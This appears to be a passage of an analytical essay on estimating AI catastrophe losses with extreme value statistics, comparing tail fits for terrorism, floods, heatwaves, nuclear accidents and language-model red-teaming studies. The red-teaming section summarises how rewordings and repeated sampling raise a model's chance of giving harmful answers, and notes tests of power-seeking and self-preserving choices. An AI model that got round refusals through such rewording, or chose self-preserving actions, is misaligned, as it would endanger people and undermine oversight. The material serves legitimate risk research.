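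Some forms of damage begin only when a loss is already very large. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction and grounded aircraft. A $5 million loss does not cause insurers to withdraw like this, so a record of $5 million losses contains no information about the damage that follows when they do.

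New capabilities are a further problem. Trout and colleagues mention fears that future models will have dangerous abilities in synthetic biology. Losses caused by chatbots and driver-assistance systems are poor evidence about a harm those systems could not cause.

Assuming a single process is therefore reasonable for fraud and many cyberattacks. The assumption is much weaker for failures of shared models and for dangerous new capabilities, which are also more likely to cause a loss thousands of times larger than any so far.

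### Do AI deaths follow a power law?

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens disagreed about this in comments on Dickens's post *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), which calls AI the most important source of existential risk. Dickens had estimated, off the cuff, a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years.

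Grilo then compared extinction with the loss of 10% of the population. For α he used 1.60, an average from power laws fitted to battle deaths per war. With that α, an event ten times as deadly is 10^1.60, or about 40, times as rare. The chance of losing at least 10% of the population should therefore be

$$\frac{0.06}{10^{-1.60}}=\frac{0.06}{0.0251}=2.39$$

This is 239%, which is impossible.

Dickens kept the 6% and rejected the power law. He thinks superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one. He could imagine a partial catastrophe, such as an AI destroying several cities with a country's nuclear weapons, but he put the chance of AI killing about 10% of people in the next ten years at around one in a thousand. By his figures, the chance of losing at least 10% of the population is only slightly above 6%. His exceedance curve is therefore nearly flat from 10% of the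 population to everyone, like the curve for the two invented processes between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Grilo thinks a power law is more likely to overstate than understate extinction risk, because deaths cannot exceed the whole population and real tails tend to fall faster as they approach that limit. He estimates the risk over the next ten years at below one in a million. Dickens replied that even someone 99% confident in the power law would get most of their extinction estimate from the 1% chance that it is wrong.

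Grilo's calculation shows that three beliefs are inconsistent: a 6% chance of extinction, a power law with α = 1.60, and a low chance of losing 10% of the population. It does not show which one is false. Someone who already has reason to think AI harms follow that power law should reject the 6% estimate, but Dickens has no such reason.

The 239% also depends on two details. The first is that it scales probabilities, whereas a power law relates rates. A 6% chance corresponds to 0.062 expected events in ten years, and 40 times that is about 2.5 events, or a probability of just over 90%. That is a possible value, but still far higher than either man believes. The second detail, which matters more, is the value of α. Cirillo and Taleb's fit to wars implies an α of about 0.63, and Grilo's method gives 26% with that value. (His 1.60 may be the exponent of the density instead of α.) A 6% chance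 of extinction is therefore compatible with a heavy enough power law, but only for someone who also accepts about a one-in-four chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within ten years.

AI incident data cannot settle the disagreement, because the deadliest civilian accident clearly involving AI killed three people. Grilo's α comes from wars, and Dickens's all-or-nothing model comes from reasoning about superintelligence.

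### Dragon kings

Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an event that is far larger than the rest of the distribution would predict and has a different cause from the smaller events, often a feedback that amplifies it. "King" refers to a king's wealth, which can far exceed what the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and "dragon" refers to an animal unlike the others. In one of his examples, a material is under stress and the energy released by its small cracks follows a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it.

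Nuclear accidents are closer to the AI case. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) studied 15 radiation releases on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase in radiation. Eleven were between about 3.5 and 5. The other four, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were between 7 and 8. A power law fitted without using the exact sizes of those four implies that only about one of the 15 releases should exceed 7. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that accidents above about 5 become uncontrollable as one failure leads to another.

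A model with a separate cluster for the four largest releases fitted better than a single power law, with a p-value of 0.04. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a similar test in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) gave false alarms 16% of the time, instead of the intended 10%, on 15 simulated observations with no outliers.

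The evidence was weaker still when Wheatley and colleagues measured the accidents in dollars. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, two of the four largest releases, did not cause comparably large financial losses. The p-values for the three costliest accidents were around 0.1, and the largest losses still lay close to a straight line. Whether the largest accidents seem to come from a different process can therefore depend on the unit used to measure them.

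The 1999 rainfall in Venezuela, which far exceeded the estimates from earlier data, may be another case. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a study by Süveges and Davison that divided the heavy rainfalls at the airport into three types. Two were single-day storms with a maximum possible size. The third was long rainy periods, which had a heavy tail, and the disaster was one of these. But the study's data included the disaster, so it does not show that anyone could have identified the dangerous type beforehand.

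### Testing for a dragon king

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, propose a test that needs only a few dozen observations. The analyst ranks n losses from largest to smallest and calculates, for each rank k,

$$z_k=k\,\ln\frac{x_k}{x_{k+1}}$$

For the smallest loss, the threshold u replaces the next loss. If every loss follows the same power law, the z values are independent and have the same average. To test whether the r largest losses are different, the analyst divides the average of the first r z values by the average of the rest. A ratio far above 1 suggests a dragon king. The p-value comes from an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom, whatever the value of α.

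For the earlier invented list of 20 losses, the largest of which is $58 million, the test with r = 1 gives a p-value of 0.23. Adding a $1 billion loss, 17 times the previous record, gives 0.11, which is still above Pisarenko and Sornette's cut-off of 0.10. Adding a $10 billion loss instead gives 0.02. If two $10 billion losses occurred, the test with r = 1 would miss both because the largest would be no bigger than the next, a problem statisticians call masking.

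False alarms are also common if the ordinary losses do not quite follow a power law. Wheatley and Sornette simulated 30 observations from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assumed. The false-alarm rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 50%, and a check of whether the data fit the assumed distribution missed the mismatch about half the time.

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, concluded that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature". They examined US catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004, the largest of which came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of the three looked like outliers against a Pareto distribution fitted to all the losses. When Janczura and Weron instead fitted a power law to the upper tail, leaving out the top 1%, none of the three looked like an outlier.

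Sornette and Ouillon reply that needing a separate distribution for the largest events is itself evidence of a second mechanism. However, a single distribution that curves on logarithmic axes can produce the same pattern. Evidence of a different cause, such as the sequence of failures in a nuclear accident, is more convincing than a poor fit. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence for dragon kings as inconclusive in several cases and still disputed for earthquakes.

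For AI, the tests have a more basic limitation. They can only examine large events that have already happened.

### A model of AI catastrophe as a threshold crossing

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive the tail from a mechanism instead of data. In his model, a control parameter *a* varies randomly. It might represent an AI system's computing resources, its autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. While *a* is below a critical value *a_c*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above *a_c*, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one.

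The size of the loss depends on how far a passes the critical value. Perrier assumes that the harmful state grows as (a − a_c)^m, where m is 1/2 in his main example, and that the loss Y grows as the power p of that state. For large y and some constant C, this gives

$$P(Y>y)\approx P\left(a>a_c+C\,y^{1/(mp)}\right)$$

If the chance of passing the critical value by more than s falls as s to the power −b, the loss has a heavy tail with α = b/(mp). But if that chance falls exponentially and mp is 1, the loss has an exponential tail, so the jump alone does not produce a heavy tail. Perrier has to assume a "suitable tail" for the control parameter, and he uses no data to support that assumption.

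The proof is also inconsistent. Perrier's theorem requires the margin above a_c to shrink to zero as y increases, but in his formula the margin grows. If it did shrink, the probability of a loss above y would level off at the probability of crossing a_c, so there would be no power law. One could repair the model by assuming that harm is greatest just above a_c and declines as (a − a_c)^(−mp). This would give a heavy tail with α = 1/(mp) without any special assumption about the tail of a, but it is hard to see why barely crossing the threshold should do the most damage.

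Even without a reliable formula for the tail, the model is a useful example of how a catastrophe could occur without smaller losses of the same kind. Perrier suggests finding the critical parameters and keeping them well below their thresholds. But he does not identify the control parameter in a real AI system, so nobody can yet measure how close a system is to a_c.

A parameter such as autonomy would probably rise over the years instead of varying around a fixed level, and attackers would change their methods. An analyst can allow for this by adding a time trend to the rate of losses or to ξ, but a short record has too little data to estimate the trend reliably. Wheatley and colleagues had 103 nuclear losses above $20 million and found that the distribution changed around 1980, which left 44 losses before the change and 59 after it. With 20 AI losses spread evenly over five years, the 95%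 interval for the yearly change in the rate would run from a fall of 26% to a rise of 36%. Over ten years, the rate could therefore fall or rise by a factor of about 21. A trend in ξ is even harder to estimate. If ξ is about 1 and σ is constant, the estimated change in ξ over the five years has a standard error of about 1.3, so an analyst could not distinguish a tail that is rapidly getting heavier from one that is getting lighter.

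## Extrapolations checked against outcomes

An analyst can check an extrapolation by fitting the tail to part of the data and comparing the estimate with larger values left out of the fit. The most convincing check is a forecast published before the outcome. A fit made after a disaster, using only the data from before it, is weaker evidence because the analyst knows what happened and can keep trying models until one makes the disaster look likely.

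### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory to the results of a small test to predict the worst result among far more queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

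A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. It is more informative than a single pass or fail, because two queries that have produced no harmful answers so far may have very different chances of producing one.

Since p cannot exceed 1, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score that has no maximum:

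$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A p of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a p of one half has a score of 0.37. They assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to a GPD with ξ = 0. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm then falls in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where a is negative. They fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

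$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

(The published formula has the sign of b reversed.) Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to have a p of about 0.017, or one harmful answer in 60 tries, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers.

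Jones and colleagues base the assumption that ξ = 0 on a loose analogy with how language models improve with more training data. They offer the analogy as intuition, not proof, so the forecasts have to be judged by how well they match outcomes.

In the main test, another model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true value. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

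The tail method's forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A lognormal model fitted to all the test queries, not only the worst, missed by 2.4 orders, or a factor of 250. The tail method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

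The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but in a related experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

The paper's introduction gives a better result, but only for one setting. In that setting, 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Each set of 100,000 queries allows only one separate test of that size, so this result is based on fewer trials than the forecasts for 10,000 queries.

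Fitting the tail separately helped much more when Jones and colleagues forecast how common dangerous queries would be. They chose a level of p so high that the test set could not measure the fraction of queries above it, then estimated that fraction. On average, the tail method was off by a factor of about 6 and the lognormal by a factor of about 4,500. Ordinary queries were a very poor guide to the worst ones, which is the reason for using peaks over threshold.

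Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for useful harmful information. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal.

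### Measuring each query more cheaply

Repeated sampling requires many answers when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce that number. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered version. They weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the altered version's. The weighted average estimates p for the original model, and it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

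Testing a model with a single answer per query can be very misleading. In their test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, received 313 harmful requests with no attempt to trick it. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely response, but 74% at least once in 10,000 tries at each request.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the risk from unseen queries. They had 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used a random 30% of them to predict the worst results among the rest. If F(τ) is the fraction of test queries with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

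$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions were close, but they involved almost no extrapolation. Angell and colleagues used the observed fractions and did not fit a tail. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many queries follow. The two sets were also very similar, because nearly every request appeared in both. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all of them fell into the larger set was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500.

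The effect of wording is more worrying for any forecast. For one request, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Llama's p from about one in 8 million to 28%. A forecast based on one group of users could fail badly for another group that phrases the same requests differently.

### Why more queries are not larger harms

These studies are good evidence that developers can predict some rare outputs before release, but they provide much less evidence about how severe the resulting harm could be.

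Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so by design they all came from a single, unchanging distribution, as the theory requires. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that users use models in new ways. Drawing more queries from the same source would not reveal a separate process behind the largest losses, such as the failure of a shared supplier.

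They could also generate as many queries as they needed, so they could check every forecast against an outcome. But nobody can rerun five years of AI use repeatedly to see how large the worst loss tends to be.

The predicted quantity is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Once the worst query succeeds nearly every time, there is nothing left to extrapolate. Severity has no known maximum near the observed losses, and it depends on what happens after the model answers. The same dangerous information could cause no harm when given to one user but help another kill thousands. A forecast of p can therefore improve an estimate of how often dangerous outputs occur, but it provides no information about ξ for the harm.

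Even for query volume, the tests cover far fewer queries than real use. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But going from 90,000 queries to a billion takes about four tenfold increases, twice as many as going from 900 to 90,000, and the result would be hard to check.

### From near misses to crashes

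Road-safety researchers face a similar shortage of severe events and use near misses to estimate how often crashes will happen. One measure is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of five seconds is harmless, half a second is a near miss, and zero is a crash. Cameras at a junction can record many short gaps in a few weeks, whereas crashes there may be years apart.

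The analyst puts a minus sign in front of each gap, so that more dangerous encounters have higher values, and fits a GPD to the values above a threshold. The fitted chance of reaching zero is the chance of a crash. Suppose a junction has 20 gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds each week, and the fit gives σ = 0.3 seconds and ξ = −0.1. The chance that one of these encounters ends in a crash is

$$\left(1-\frac{0.1\times 1.5}{0.3}\right)^{10}=0.5^{10}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

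which implies about one crash a year. With the same σ, an estimate of ξ = 0 would imply seven crashes a year. With ξ = −0.2, the fitted maximum would be exactly zero, and crashes would be impossible. Short gaps alone may not distinguish these values, but a few years of police records from the same junction would.

Automated vehicles suit this method because their sensors record every close approach. The extrapolation is also short, since a crash lies only slightly beyond the shortest time gaps. But the gap does not determine how many people a crash kills, so even an accurate crash rate would leave the tail of severity unknown.

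Applying the method to other AI systems would require a measure that reaches a known value when harm occurs. Counting an AI agent's attempts at forbidden actions would not be enough, because a count does not measure how close each attempt came to causing damage.

### An attack as deadly as 9/11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 was likely, given the other attacks on record. The database they used lists 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. The New York attacks killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in the database.

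Above ten deaths, the attacks follow a power law with α of about 1.4. (Clauset and Woodard give the exponent of the density, which is 2.4.) The expected number of attacks at least as deadly as 9/11 is then

$$994\times\left(\frac{2{,}749}{10}\right)^{-1.4}\approx 0.38$$

which corresponds to a 32% chance of at least one in 40 years. For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data, resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times and refitted the tail each time.

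| Fit without 9/11 | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The stretched exponential and lognormal curves eventually fall faster than any power law, but their estimates differ from the power law's by at most a factor of about three. The choice of curve matters much less here than it would for a target a thousand times larger, because the tail contains nearly a thousand attacks and the target is less than six times the size of the next largest attack.

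Clauset and Woodard reasonably conclude that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, but nobody could have made their estimate in 2001. The fit includes six years of later attacks, including the second deadliest in the data, which was in Iraq in 2007. When they used only attacks before 1998, which were mainly international, they estimated a 48% chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11, with a 90% interval of 31% to 61%. This is closer to a real forecast, although they made it with the outcome in mind. We also cannot tell from one event whether the true chance was 11%, 35% or 48%.

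The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, applied the method to simulated data for which the true probability was known. In four of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. One of these two used data from a GPD, for which the method tended to set the threshold too low and fit too heavy a tail.

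Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other critics doubted that terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution. The yearly number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%, which gives some support to treating the severity distribution as stable while the rate changes.

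Clauset and Woodard also published a true forecast, for 2012 to 2021, from data that included 9/11. They put the chance of another attack on that scale at 19% to 46%, depending on the curve fitted, if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year. The range was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000. Including 9/11 made little difference. Under the power law, the chance that any one deadly attack is that large rose from about 2.7 to 3.1 in 100,000, partly because the forecast assumed a slightly larger share of severe attacks.

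No single attack in those ten years killed as many people as 9/11, unless one counts the Islamic State's killings of Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014 as one attack. If the middle scenario was about right, the chance of no such attack was 54% to 81%, so the outcome is consistent with the forecast but is only weak evidence for it. If there were closer to 10,000 attacks a year, the power law gave only a 6% chance of no such attack, and the outcome would be evidence against the power law. A severity forecast therefore depends on a forecast of how many events will occur, which may be just as uncertain for AI incidents.

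### Rainfall that should have taken millions of years

The rainfall that devastated Vargas, Venezuela, in December 1999 was almost three times the previous daily record at the local airport, according to *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003). Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern before the disaster. Coles and Pericchi reanalysed the earlier data to see whether better methods would have given a warning.

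*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) extended that work. The airport's yearly maxima go back to 1951 and its daily measurements to 1961. The table shows the estimated return period of the 1999 rainfall. The Gumbel distribution is the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV) with ξ fixed at zero.

| Model | Return period from data before the disaster | Return period with the disaster included |
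|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 17.6 million years | – |
| GEV, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 4,280 years | – |
| GEV, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 660 years | – |
| Daily data, same distribution all year, Bayesian | 260 years | 116 years |
| Daily data, two seasons, Bayesian | 130 years | 70 years |

The first column falls by a factor of about 135,000 from top to bottom, although none of the estimates uses observations from after the disaster. Most of the fall comes from estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero. The Bayesian fits average over all plausible parameter values, and those that give heavier tails contribute most of the probability of an enormous rainfall. Using daily data and allowing for a wet and a dry season each lower the estimate further.

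All of these changes are good statistical practice, but Coles and his colleagues made them after the disaster, when a model that gave 130 years looked better than one that gave 4,280. The last row shows that a careful analyst could have seen the danger in 1998, but not that the analyst would have chosen that model.

Sisson and colleagues found much the same at Lake Managua in Nicaragua. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch sent more than twice as much water into the lake as any earlier storm on record. They fitted models to 64 yearly maxima from before the hurricane. The Gumbel model gave a return period of about 820,000 years for Mitch's inflow, the GEV about 920 years, and the Bayesian version of the GEV about 310 years.

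The log-likelihoods of the Gumbel and GEV fits to the 64 observations differed by only 2.2. This is enough to reject the Gumbel model at the 5% level, but the return periods from the two fits differed by a factor of 900.

The Bayesian GEV would have given the best warning in Venezuela, but because it allows very heavy tails, it may exaggerate the danger elsewhere. At San Juan in Puerto Rico, where no comparable disaster had occurred, it gave a 1,000-year daily rainfall of 1,404 mm. Sisson and colleagues report that hydrologists object to such figures as physically unrealistic.

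### Temperatures above the fitted maximum

In late June 2021 a heatwave broke temperature records across the Pacific Northwest. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) puts the toll at hundreds to over a thousand excess deaths. Two research teams later fitted the GEV to the hottest day of each earlier summer. Their estimates of ξ were negative, which implies an upper limit on temperature. The heatwave exceeded that limit, so its probability under the fitted models was zero.

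One of the teams averaged the weather stations in a fixed area, while the other analysed each station separately. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, argue that both approaches lose information, because one heatwave affects many stations at once. They fitted a joint model to data from 438 stations from 1950 to 2020. The model also accounted for greenhouse gases, drought and ocean conditions. At more than 96% of the stations, the median estimate of the maximum possible temperature was above the temperature reached in 2021.

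This is a modest improvement. A maximum above the observed temperature makes the event possible under the model, but its estimated probability could still be extremely low. Zhang and colleagues also designed the model after the heatwave, specifically to make the event less "unexplainable".

Including the heatwave in the ordinary fits guarantees that they treat it as possible, but it also makes the fits worse. At many stations, the p-value of a goodness-of-fit test fell from above 0.2 to below 0.05. Zhang and colleagues report this as a sign that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution. The meteorology gives that idea some support, because condensation over the Pacific had heated the air several days before it reached the region. However, *Extremes on Rewind* points out that similar factors contributed to earlier heatwaves, and that several of these factors were exceptionally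 strong in 2021. Extreme value statistics cannot easily distinguish a new process from an unusual combination of familiar ones.

Forecasts made several days ahead from the state of the atmosphere predicted the heatwave well. A model of how an event develops can therefore work when extrapolation from decades of past maxima does not, but a few days' warning doesn't help set building codes or insurance premiums.

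### Catastrophes that kill a share of humanity

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, estimated how often the worst disasters in history had killed different shares of the world's population. The pattern he found for disasters that killed more than 1% of people does not hold for smaller ones. The exceedance curve may bend near 1%, or historians may have missed many of the smaller disasters. Either explanation is a reason for caution about estimates of extinction risk, because no data exist that could show a similar failure at 50% or 100%.

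### How far each extrapolation reached

The natural disasters above are a biased sample of extrapolations. Statisticians reanalysed them because they had exceeded earlier estimates, and few people would publish a study of an estimate that was not exceeded. If 10,000 weather stations all had perfect models, about ten of them would still exceed their 1,000-year level in an average year. An event with a return period of 4,280 years would happen at one of those stations about twice a year, so the second estimate for Venezuela may have been roughly right and the event at the airport bad luck. Bad luck does not plausibly explain the failure of the Gumbel estimate, since an event with a return period of 17.6 million years would occur at one of the 10,000 stations only once in 1,760 years on average.

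The table leaves out the $200 billion cyber loss that analysts extrapolated from insurance claims, and Cirillo and Taleb's average death tolls for wars and epidemics, because no outcome has yet tested them.

| Extrapolation | How far beyond the data | Estimate | Outcome | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, worst query | 10 to 900 times as many queries | Highest elicitation probability | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | Used held-out data |
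| Angell and colleagues, unseen rewordings | About twice as many queries | Chance of a query above a given risk | Close match | Used held-out data, but from the same requests |
| Clauset and Woodard, 9/11 | More than 5 times the next highest death toll | 11% to 35% in 40 years | Happened once | No, and the fit used later attacks |
| Clauset and Woodard, 2012–2021 | As deadly as the worst attack in the data | 19% to 46% at 2,000 attacks a year | Did not happen, on the usual definition of an attack | Yes |
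| Sisson and colleagues, Lake Managua | More than twice the previous record | 310 to 820,000 years | Happened in 1998 | No, but the fit used only earlier data |
| Sisson and colleagues, Venezuela | Almost 3 times the previous record | 130 years to 17.6 million years | Happened in 1999 | No, but the fit used only earlier data |
| Single-station and area-average heatwave fits | Above the fitted maximum | Impossible | Happened in 2021 | No, but the fits used only earlier data |

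Only one row is a forecast published before the outcome, and it did not extrapolate beyond the largest event in its data. In the tests of physical size or death toll, the largest measured extrapolation was less than sixfold. California's threshold is about eight times the damages from the Florida Tesla crash, just outside that range, and OpenAI's is roughly 1,600 times those damages, far outside it. The language-model forecasts covered a comparable ratio, but in the number of queries rather than the size of the harm.

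## What a fitted tail can contribute to a risk assessment

Many decisions about AI losses require little or no extrapolation. An insurer that covers losses up to $10 million has little need to know how often $100 billion losses occur, and a regulator may only want to know whether this year was worse than last year.

### Decisions close to the data

Suppose an insurer covers the part of each loss that lies between a and b dollars. The expected yearly cost is the area under the exceedance curve between those two amounts:

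$$\int_a^b \Lambda(x)\,dx$$

The table applies this to a power law with four losses a year above $1 million. All three values of α are compatible with the 20 invented losses.

| Part of each loss covered | Yearly cost, α = 1.5 | Yearly cost, α = 1 | Yearly cost, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $5.5 million | $9.2 million | $13.3 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $1.7 million | $9.2 million | $26 million |
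| $1 billion to $10 billion | $0.17 million | $9.2 million | $105 million |

In the first row, the highest estimate is 2.4 times the lowest. An insurer can add a margin for that difference and correct the price as claims come in. In the last row, the highest is about 600 times the lowest, and the insurer might wait decades for a claim that would show which estimate was closer to the truth.

A fitted tail also helps analysts compare years whose records start at different sizes. If one year's list is complete only above $2 million and the next year's above $1 million, an analyst can compare the fitted rates of losses above $5 million. Small counts make this comparison less informative. If one year has four losses and the next has eight, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time even if the rate had not changed. With 40 and 80 losses, the chance would be below 1 in 1,000, but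 the increase could still be due to people using AI twice as much.

The third use is to check a model built from scenarios. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends comparing a risk model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters with the record. Suppose a scenario model predicts 12 losses above $10 million in five years, and the record contains two. If the model were right, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 1,900, so either the model overestimates how often losses of this size occur or the record is missing most of them. A model that predicted four losses would pass, since the chance of two or fewer would be 24%. Passing is only weak support for the model's estimate of catastrophes, because catastrophes may have different causes from smaller losses.

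### Why a low fitted rate does not establish safety

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a certain catastrophe at a rate of up to 1 in 5,000 a year, and a fitted tail gives 1 in 10,000. The fit seems to show that the risk is acceptable. But as Ord and his colleagues point out, a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

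$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Let the analyst be 95% confident in the fit and give the other 5% to an alternative in which the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 100. Then

$$0.95\times 0.0001+0.05\times 0.01=0.000595$$

or about 6 in 10,000. That is three times the tolerance level, and 84% of it comes from the alternative. Improving the fit hardly helps. If better data cut the fitted probability to one in a million, the total would still be about 5 in 10,000.

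To meet the tolerance level, the analyst would have to reduce the alternative's weight to about 1%. Five years without a catastrophe reduce it only from 5% to 4.8%, because five such years are 95% likely under the alternative. Reaching 1% this way would take about 165 years without a catastrophe.

The 5% chance of error can be compared with error rates in published papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors that never lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and copying mistakes.

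Ord and his colleagues distinguish errors in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. For a fitted tail, a calculation error might be the wrong σ, as in the published average for epidemics. A model error might be a missing process. Their example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out lithium-7's contribution. An extrapolation over three orders of magnitude is open to both kinds of error, so a 5% chance of error looks too low.

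The argument is stronger when the claimed probability is lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts an extreme case, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Uncertainty about the model can lower the estimate as well as raise it, but not equally. An alternative model with 5% weight can lower a fitted probability by at most 5% of its value, but it can raise a very small one many times over. There is less room for an increase if the fitted probability is already high, as it may be with an infinite-mean power law.

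A more serious reply is that someone has to justify the 1 in 100 and the 5%. Ord and colleagues concede that the probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The table shows the combined probability, per 10,000, for other values.

| Weight on the alternative | Alternative gives 1 in 1,000 | Alternative gives 1 in 100 | Alternative gives 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
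| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 51 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 21 | 201 |

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a similar move in debates over the value of the far future. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) argues that people can always think up more high-stakes possibilities, and that most of these deserve extremely low probabilities because they exclude one another. Anyone who gives one of them a 1% chance therefore needs to justify that number. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replied that his 1% was only an illustration of his point that even 99% confidence in a low-stakes model does not make the expected stakes low.

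Both points apply to AI losses. The 6 in 10,000 figure is an illustration, not an estimate. But a company that says its risk is below a tolerance level is making a claim about the whole formula, so it has to defend low values for both terms. Some alternatives also have an obvious mechanism, such as a fault in a model that thousands of companies share. A fit to everyday losses provides no reason to give that possibility a weight below 1%.

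### What happened when banks had to do this

Bank regulators once relied on fitted tails for very rare losses. Under the advanced measurement approach, a bank used its own model to set the capital it held against operational losses. That capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence, according to *Operational Risk*, a set of study notes for risk managers. The bank therefore had to estimate a total that its yearly losses would exceed only once in 1,000 years, using records that covered a tiny fraction of that time.

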